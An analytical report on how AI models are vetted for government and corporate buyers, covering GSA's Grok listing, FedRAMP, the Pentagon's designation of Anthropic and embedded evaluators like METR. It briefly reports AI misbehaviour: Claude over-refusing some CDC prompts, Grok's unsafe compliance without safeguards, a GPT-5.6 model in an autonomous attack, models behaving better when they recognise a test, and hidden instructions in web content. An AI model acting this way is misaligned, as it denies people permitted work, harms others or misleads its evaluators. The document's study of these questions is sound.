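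The email weakens the listing as evidence, though it doesn't prove that anyone told the testers what to find. If GSA was going to list Grok whatever the tests showed, the listing had a likelihood ratio of 1, even if the testers did excellent work. The findings could still be informative, but private buyers saw only the listing. The deal also covered both Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, but the official didn't name Grok 4 Fast among the models the team had tested. Whitman had said that GSA approves "families" of models, which may explain why the deal included it.

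The deal also did not mean that Grok had passed a FedRAMP review. GSA said the deal gave agencies "secure access", but it also offered an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that follow FedRAMP's requirements. FedScoop reported in April 2026 that xAI was still seeking FedRAMP authorization at the high level, with the Agriculture Department as its sponsor.

#### The officials' warnings

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let Grok into classified systems. Days later came The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), based largely on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. They described several warnings:

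- A GSA team had sent the agency's top officials a report concluding that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".
- The NSA had found in a classified review in November 2024 that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, didn't have.
- Under the Biden administration, CDAO had declined to pursue Grok, partly because xAI had done too little red-teaming of its own.
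- The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos about Grok's safety. Johnson later resigned, in part over the low priority given to safety.

The GSA report doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that agencies could use Grok 4 within guidelines, because a model can be unsafe without filters and acceptable with them. In that case, its safety depends on how each agency sets it up. GSA's own decisions are harder to reconcile. Its officials had instructions to put xAI's logo on USAi, the platform GSA had built for agencies to try models, yet USAi offered no Grok models, largely because of safety concerns. Agencies could buy Grok through GSA but couldn't try it there first.

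These four warnings aren't all independent. The NSA's conclusion had already discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, so the Pentagon's doubts may partly repeat the NSA's. The NSA's review and CDAO's refusal also concerned earlier versions of the model. GSA's team did its own testing, so at least two separate examinations had worrying results. Counting the politicians and campaigners who quoted the article as further evidence would be the same correlation-neglect mistake, this time in favor of distrust.

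#### The answers

Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA had evaluated Grok rigorously under its established procedures and would keep it on the schedule. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok on its AI platform. Neither addressed the specific findings. xAI and Musk didn't respond to the Journal.

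Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 15 March (Warren, 2026), asking for the agreement on classified use, a summary of the GSA and NSA concerns, and an account of how the Pentagon had dealt with each concern. She also asked whether it had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, and wanted answers by 30 March. Much of her evidence came from the Journal's article, so the letter adds little to the case against Grok. Her questions are still useful because the records she requested would show what the Pentagon checked.

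Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and more than 30 other organisations had objected to the government's use of Grok since August 2025. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reported that in October they asked OMB to suspend its use and urged GSA to publish its assessment of the model. They argued that Grok broke an executive order requiring the government to buy "truth-seeking" AI, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology policy director, had confirmed this in a Senate hearing. That overstates what he said, because he agreed that a model that wasn't truth-seeking or accurate would violate the order but didn't say that Grok was one. xAI sent FedScoop an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies", and GSA and OMB didn't reply.

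Public Citizen has since filed Freedom of Information Act requests for GSA's and OMB's records of the decision. Those records could show whether the safety team reached its view before or after the White House took an interest.

### ChatGPT and the priority list

FedRAMP, unlike OneGov, does review security. In August 2025 it began moving some AI chatbots to the front of its queue. To qualify, a service had to meet all five of FedRAMP's criteria:

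| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Business features: single sign-on, automatic account management, access limits based on a person's role, and real-time analytics | Mostly cybersecurity |
| Separation and protection of customers' data, with nothing a model learns from that data leaving the customer's environment without permission | Cybersecurity |
| Demand from at least five of the 24 largest agencies, or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers | Neither |
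| Availability through GSA's schedule | Neither |
| Ability to meet the FedRAMP 20x requirements within two months of acceptance | Cybersecurity |

None of the five is about model safety. Two are commercial, and GSA's deals made those easier to meet. Sources told FedScoop that the $1 deals seemed designed to get agencies to authorize the tools sooner. The low price could raise demand, which could earn a vendor priority, and the resulting FedRAMP listing would encourage more agencies to sign up. FedRAMP has good reason to review popular services first. But only the FedRAMP listing involved a required security review, which matters to a company that counts the GSA deal, the agencies' interest and the listing as separate endorsements.

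ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, and more than five large agencies had asked for it. It was due to complete authorization at the low level by early November 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had received authorization at the moderate level. Agencies could then use OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-5.5, in the approved environment.

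### When the model changes

Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack.

GPT-5.6 went through a federal review before its public release on 9 July. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, it was the first American frontier model to be cleared through a government access process. This review was separate from the security authorization under which agencies now use the model.

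There is a good argument for letting the authorization carry over. FedRAMP mainly examines logins, encryption, monitoring and how software flaws are fixed, and most of these stay the same when a provider changes models. GPT-5.6 came out less than three months after OpenAI announced the authorization that covered GPT-5.5. If every new model needed a three-month review, agencies would always be at least one model behind the public. Agencies might also be less safe, since a newer model can be better at refusing harmful requests or ignoring instructions hidden in a document.

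The argument is weaker for models that act on their own. In April OpenAI said that agencies would soon get Codex, its coding tool, which can run programs. If an attacker tricks a model like that, or it misbehaves by itself, the damage depends on both what the model can do and how well the provider guards its servers. A more capable model can therefore make the same service riskier even if its security controls stay the same.

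Small risks also add up. If each new model had a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that the last security review wouldn't have covered, the chance of at least one such fault after four updates without new tests would be about 19%.

A sensible compromise would be to let the review of the hosting carry over but have GSA run its three USAi evaluations on each new version of the model. Agencies could keep using the old version until the results came in. Retesting only new versions would be too narrow, because Grok's July 2025 outburst seems to have come from a new instruction, not a new model. Providers should also have to report changes to the system prompt and to the tools a model can use. They might do so through FedRAMP's process for notifying the government of significant changes, which OpenAI says it will use to add features.

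After the attack, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should stay out of the federal market, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). FedRAMP expects providers to deal with serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days. This makes certified services harder to attack, but it doesn't help an agency judge whether a new model is likely to misuse its own access.

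### Perplexity and the vendors' announcements

Will reported that Perplexity's Class C certificate, the first under the complete 20x rules, allows GSA and the Agriculture Department to use the certified products. In its blog post, Perplexity said the certificate brought "live web search and source-cited answers within its certified environment". It also said it wanted to give "accurate" AI to people who serve the country.

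FedRAMP doesn't measure how accurate a chatbot's answers are, so a buyer can't use the certificate to check a vendor's accuracy claims. Live web search also brings in material from outside the certified environment, including pages with false information or hidden instructions.

OpenAI used similar language in April. It said the 20x process "did not require choosing between speed and rigor", and that agencies would no longer have to choose between "cutting-edge AI and trusted deployment environments". Elsewhere in the announcement it was more careful, saying that use was subject to each agency's own authorization decision and that agencies could inspect the supporting evidence. Both companies were addressing government customers, but an insurer's purchasing staff can also see the word "trusted" in these announcements.

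In September 2026 OpenAI extended its discounted federal price to state, local and tribal governments. A city that buys at that price isn't covered by the federal presumption of adequacy, so it has to decide for itself how far to rely on the federal review.

FedRAMP believes that services with pilot 20x certificates, including ChatGPT, are already widely used across government, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace. It therefore can't yet say how many agencies have relied on its approval to adopt a chatbot.

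### The case for speed

Slow approval has drawbacks too, because federal employees want chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else. OpenAI reports that agencies already use its tools to speed up permits, summarise documents and translate services. If staff can't get an approved tool, some will probably paste government documents into a public one. GSA says it started the OneGov deals because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, and a $1 trial is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool is useful.

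GSA also puts the savings from its AI deals at about $1.4 billion. That figure is harder to rely on, because a discount saves money only on software an agency would otherwise have bought.

Agencies could save a lot of work by sharing the testing. If 24 agencies each spent 400 hours testing the same chatbot, the total would be 9,600 hours. A single shared test of 2,000 hours could be five times as thorough as any of theirs and would save 7,600 hours. USAi is an attempt at this. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026).

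The savings are worthwhile only if agencies can see the findings as well as the approval. An agency deciding whether to buy Grok needed to know that it behaved badly without safeguards, and which guidelines GSA's safety team had in mind. Publishing this information wouldn't have delayed the deal much, because the team had already given its results to the chief data officer's office.

According to GSA, it signed an agreement in March 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which will supply tools and methods for evaluating models in real federal work. GSA had offered Grok to every agency six months earlier.

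## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

If buyers choose a vendor because a prominent customer did, some may also leave when that customer does. A test came in early 2026, when the US government publicly condemned Anthropic, whose Claude models it had been offering to agencies for $1. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning it found that the company's products threaten national security and barred them from covered contracts. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for government contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that no American company had received this designation before.

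### From contract dispute to designation

Until then the government had repeatedly endorsed Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin lists the endorsements in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA authorized Claude at FedRAMP's high level. That approval presumably covered Claude on partners' platforms, because Anthropic's own service was still waiting for FedRAMP approval in August. The Pentagon's development contract followed in July 2025.

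Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

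On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The President announced his order on social media the next afternoon. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letters, dated 3 March, were much narrower. They applied only to Pentagon purchasing, and Mayer Brown told contractors they could still use Claude outside their defence work.

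### The Pentagon's reasoning

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He described an AI model as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might get worse as the company added new data.

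Michael also said that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had become a threat when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an approval role in operations, attacked the Pentagon through the press and questioned how the military was using Claude. The claim about an approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions.

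The questioning concerned the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

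The military has good reason to worry about a supplier that might withhold its product. A commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will keep working during an operation, and a company that already refuses some uses might later refuse more. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, as Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. To designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon had to show that the company might interfere with military systems.

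There was little evidence that Anthropic could interfere with the Pentagon's use of its models. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon and cloud providers test the security of each new version before it is used in operations. The two restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. By August, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. In Judge Lin's view, this left only "trust" to set Anthropic apart.

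The closest thing to a measured fault came in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record shows that the agency was unhappy with the result.

The government's better argument didn't depend on a backdoor. The Pentagon will want newer versions of any model it uses, and the developer shapes each version in training. Government lawyers said that Anthropic could change a model's behaviour in advance without telling anyone. Tests might miss the change, because testers find only the problems they think to look for. But any developer could do the same, so the Pentagon needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. It cited the dispute over terms and Anthropic's conduct in it.

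The designation was therefore based more on terms of use than on anything the Pentagon had measured. The same two restrictions were in force when the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for Top Secret work, and Michael's memo lists no test that Claude failed. Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic refused a contract clause, so a company that refused would presumably have received it whether its security was good or bad. The designation was therefore very weak evidence about security, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Buyers learned that Anthropic will keep some restrictions under heavy pressure, which matters to a company that might want to use Claude in ways Anthropic forbids.

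### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Also "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
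| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She pointed out that the government's behaviour didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security that same week. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. The government replied that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that officials would have stopped negotiating if Anthropic's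 public statements had angered them.

The appeals court majority accepted much of the Pentagon's case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Bot Mutiny reported. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but he reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News, quotes his concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

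Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

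The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws define supply chain risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252. But they disagree about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

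The designation under the 2018 law was still in force in late 2026, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. Judge Lin's ruling still blocked the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Both disputes could last for years.

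### What Anthropic told the court about its customers

Federal agencies reacted first. Judge Lin names more than a dozen that cut off or restricted Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, which removed it from USAi the same day. The Treasury secretary cited the President's direction, and a State Department message gave the reason as "per POTUS". Because all the agencies were following one order, their decisions count as a single assessment of Claude.

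Anthropic sued on 9 March and asked for urgent protection, which meant persuading the judge that it faced serious harm. Its evidence included the following:

- More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt".
- A financial services company had paused talks on a large contract. Anthropic's lawyer put its value at $50 million at a hearing, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Wired, working from the written declaration, gave it as $15 million.
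- Customers were holding up $80 million of deals over cancellation rights.
- A financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and "explicitly tied" the cut to the dispute.
- A pharmaceutical company had asked to shorten its contract by 10 months.

Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

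Anthropic chose these examples as a litigant, and it had every reason to pick the worst ones. Judge Lin recorded the customers' inquiries as undisputed, but that means only that the government didn't contest them. Customers who inquire also may not cancel. A hundred worried customers would be alarming if Anthropic had 500 large accounts, but much less alarming if it had 50,000. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation and described the financial risk to Anthropic as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

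The deals with a stated value were also small relative to Anthropic's revenue. If customers had cancelled all of them, Anthropic would have lost about $135 million, using the larger figure for the paused contract, or about 1% of a year's revenue at its February rate. The estimate of billions therefore rested mostly on customers who might leave later.

### What happened afterwards

Most of the feared losses don't show up in Anthropic's total revenue. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled to a full year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time the company confidentially filed for a share sale. Investors had just valued it at about $965 billion.

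Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. It also asked Judge Lin to block the government's actions temporarily, warning that contractors would face significant costs to remove Anthropic's software. But Microsoft owns a stake in Anthropic, so its response is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would do.

Even parts of the government returned to Anthropic. Judge Lin cites news reports from around April that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. The NSA evidently found the model useful enough to work with a company its own department had designated a supply chain risk.

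The growth in revenue doesn't prove that the designation was harmless, because Anthropic might have grown faster without it. The company was also short of computing power, which could have hidden some of the damage. For example, if it could serve 100 large customers and 130 wanted to buy, scaring off 20 would still leave 110 customers for 100 places, and revenue would be the same. Judge Lin also suspended the President's order and Hegseth's wider ban on 26 March, so customers faced the full set of measures for only four weeks.

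On 26 October, Anthropic made available its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The filing still lists the Pentagon dispute as a risk factor, alongside the danger that AI could pose to humanity, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Earlier that month, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) described the warning that the government's attitude may harm Anthropic's relationships with customers, and noted that companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy.

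Anthropic had reason to make the harm look large in its March court declaration and small in its October prospectus, when it wanted to sell shares. But investors could sue if the prospectus left out a serious risk. The warning in it shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing, but not how many customers had left.

### Why a customer might leave

A customer might drop Anthropic because the law requires it, because it fears political trouble, or because it now thinks Claude is less safe. Only the last would mean the customer had treated the Pentagon's condemnation as information about the product.

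The evidence is strongest for **legal duty**. Agencies had to obey the President, and defence contractors had to keep Claude out of covered work. One Anthropic partner moved to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. That agency isn't part of the Pentagon, so the President's order is a more likely cause than the designation.

Legal duties can also affect work that the law doesn't cover. Under the 2018 law, contractors must check for new exclusion orders at least every three months, investigate whether they have used a banned product on a government contract, and report any such use within three business days. Suppose 500 of a firm's 10,000 staff work on defence contracts. If proving that none of the 500 used Claude, even inside another company's software, would cost $300,000 a year, and switching all 10,000 to a rival would cost $200,000 a year, the firm will switch.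 After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Fear of political trouble best explains the behavior of the private customers in Anthropic's evidence. The letters placed no limits on ordinary commercial work, yet customers worried about "the repercussions of associating with" the company. Their demands for cancellation rights also fit this explanation. A buyer that thought Claude was unsafe would probably not sign at all, but one that feared a new government order would want a quick way out. Some customers may also have worried that Anthropic would lose so much business that its service would suffer. The evidence isn't enough to distinguish that worry from fear of the government.

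There is very little evidence that customers changed their view of Claude's safety. None of the customers Anthropic described in court had found a fault in Claude or asked for new tests. Anthropic was unlikely to volunteer such a case, but the Pentagon also hadn't published any fault for customers to react to.

The case is therefore a poor test of the prediction that cascades break easily, because that prediction concerns bad news about the product. It is a somewhat better test of blame avoidance, which predicts that one prominent departure should set off many others. The biggest customer left publicly, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that no general rush to leave followed. But the government's reasons were so specific to military use that a manager at a bank could easily explain staying.

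Anthropic could use its renewal records to separate the three reasons. Suppose that 2% of customers in every group normally fail to renew each quarter. In the quarter after the designation, the figure rises to 10% among defence contractors and 5% among other American companies, but stays at 2% among foreign companies with no US government business. These foreign companies have no legal duty to leave and little to fear from Washington, so if customers had come to see Claude as less safe, more of them would probably have left. The three-point rise among other American companies would then roughly measure political fear, and the further five points among contractors would measure the effect of the law.

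## What the evidence means for testing frontier models

The Pentagon condemned Anthropic without naming a test that Claude had failed. A buyer who wants evidence of how a model behaves has to get it from people who test models, and by late 2026 some testers had much better access than before. Governments run testing institutes, and some developers now let outside evaluators work in their offices. How much a buyer can learn from these groups depends on the same things that mattered for SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP: who picked the examiner, who pays, what the examiner looked at, and what the developer can keep out of the published version.

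### Who examines frontier models, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that taxpayers fund and developers can't dismiss, so they avoid the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat. They mostly test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for how easily a user can bypass their safeguards. But they need a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release, which gives the developer some say over timing and terms.

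METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of frontier models, got better terms from developers during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. Anthropic also asked METR to review parts of its August risk report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The company did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

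On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, though it can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It now gives a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

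In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), and Transluce and Goodfire (which both study what happens inside models).

| Examiner | Who chooses it | What it examines | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Governments, though the developer must cooperate | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of particular models | Access before release |
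| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Anthropic's claims about risk, using internal data and interviews | Sensitive details, but not the whole report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with Accenture | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | More than with METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | Whatever scope each agreement sets | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

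Nobody has settled who should pay for this work. METR took no fee from Anthropic, although it accepted free tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) and used them mostly for data analysis. Its money comes from other sources, including around $71 million in commitments raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture involves much larger sums. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

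Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture will find that standard harder to meet than METR does, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. It could lose work if its findings put customers off Claude, even if Anthropic never complained.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says it is not. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with ties like these might have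 to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, since a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. The charge that METR isn't independent is easier to check against its record, because METR has published reviews that an evaluator beholden to AI companies would probably have softened.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The result is of little use to an insurer choosing a chatbot, but the assessment shows what an outside evaluator can do with good access.

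According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for just over eleven weeks. That is roughly 1,100 hours, more than twice what FedRAMP spent on GCC High. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

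Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

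Private buyers got nothing like this table for GCC High, whereas anyone who reads METR's assessment knows how much to take on trust.

Apollo Research argues that a third party can make a developer's claims more credible without giving away secrets, by inspecting the developer's private material and reporting only its conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

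Both can be right, depending on what the evaluator is reporting. An accountant can tell the public that a company's cash matches its books without publishing the bank statements, because everyone agrees on how to count cash. But if experts would read the same evidence differently, the conclusion depends on the evaluator's judgement, which outsiders can't assess without seeing the evidence. This applies to METR's assessment, since METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

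#### Disagreement in public

METR has criticised Anthropic more than once. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, but kept the original available and explained the differences. In November it reviewed the same section of the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

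These criticisms make METR's agreement stronger evidence. Suppose half of all safety arguments are sound, and an evaluator backs 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. An argument then has a 75% chance of being sound if the evaluator backs it and a 12.5% chance if the evaluator criticizes it.

If the developer can veto publication and blocks every critical review, a favourable review still means a 75% chance. But a buyer who sees no review will go on assuming that the chance is 50%, when it might be 12.5%, because developers that failed a review look the same as developers that never had one. This is why the end of Anthropic's veto matters, even though there is no sign that it ever used the veto against METR.

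### "Tested by" as a seal of approval

Some people already read a test as an approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a federal review before its release, and Stan reported the review under a headline saying the model had "US government approval". A purchasing manager who saw only the headline could easily conclude that the government had found the model safe for an insurer to use.

When developers list respected outside testers in a system card (the developer's document describing a model's abilities and tests), they encourage readers, perhaps unintentionally, to count each name as an approval. For some models, readers can check a tester's own account instead, because METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

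Testers tend to say that they don't guarantee a model's safety. The British government said early on that its AI safety institute was not a regulator and that its tests weren't meant to designate any system as safe. People at METR have publicly rejected the idea that it officially oversees all the leading developers and would warn everyone if something alarming happened. Anthropic (2026), a developer, likewise says of embedded evaluators that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility".

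A disclaimer like this didn't stop people from treating FedRAMP authorization as a government endorsement, and it probably won't work much better here. Knowing that a model was tested also doesn't help much in choosing between the leading vendors. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. If METR is as likely to test unsafe developers as safe ones, a vendor's claim that METR tested its model has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which makes it almost no evidence that the vendor is safe.

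Buyers need to know what the tester found. An insurer learns almost nothing from "Tested by AISI." The claim would be useful if the vendor said, for example, that AISI tested this version in March, that testers got past the safeguards in six hours, and that the vendor has since fixed the weakness. The insurer could then ask whether the vendor had changed the model after March.

### Why a model is harder to certify than a server

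Cyber Essentials assessors check five technical controls that security experts agree are worth having. Cotra complains that model safety has nothing equivalent. Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it's hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

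Models also change faster than audits can follow. Under FedRAMP, OpenAI's authorization carried over from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 within a few months. AISI has suggested retesting a model when its developer significantly updates it, links it to new tools such as web search, or lets customers train it further. It has also suggested retesting when outsiders find new ways to get more out of existing models. In that case, any certificate based on the earlier test would be out of date even though the vendor had changed nothing.

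The same model can be safe in one job and unsafe in another. Suppose the insurer's chatbot summarises claims accurately in every test, so staff stop reading the original documents. When the chatbot leaves out an unusual medical detail, nobody notices. The fault lies partly in how the insurer organised the work, which no test of the model would have covered. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call this the difference between a system's outputs, which evaluators measure in controlled settings, and its outcomes, which depend on who uses it and with what oversight.

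Tests can also miss rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who tries 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At that rate, a million conversations a day would produce about 100 dangerous answers. As Apollo Research has warned, models can also increasingly recognise a test and behave better than they would in real use, which weakens the evidence from any test.

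Outside evaluators also have limited access and time. Some see a model only after release, others get less than a week beforehand, and a few get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model also misses problems that arise earlier. Its example is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper says the incident began well before the final version of the model existed. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, and the danger during that time depends on how closely the company watches it. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was working to become an embedded evaluator, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

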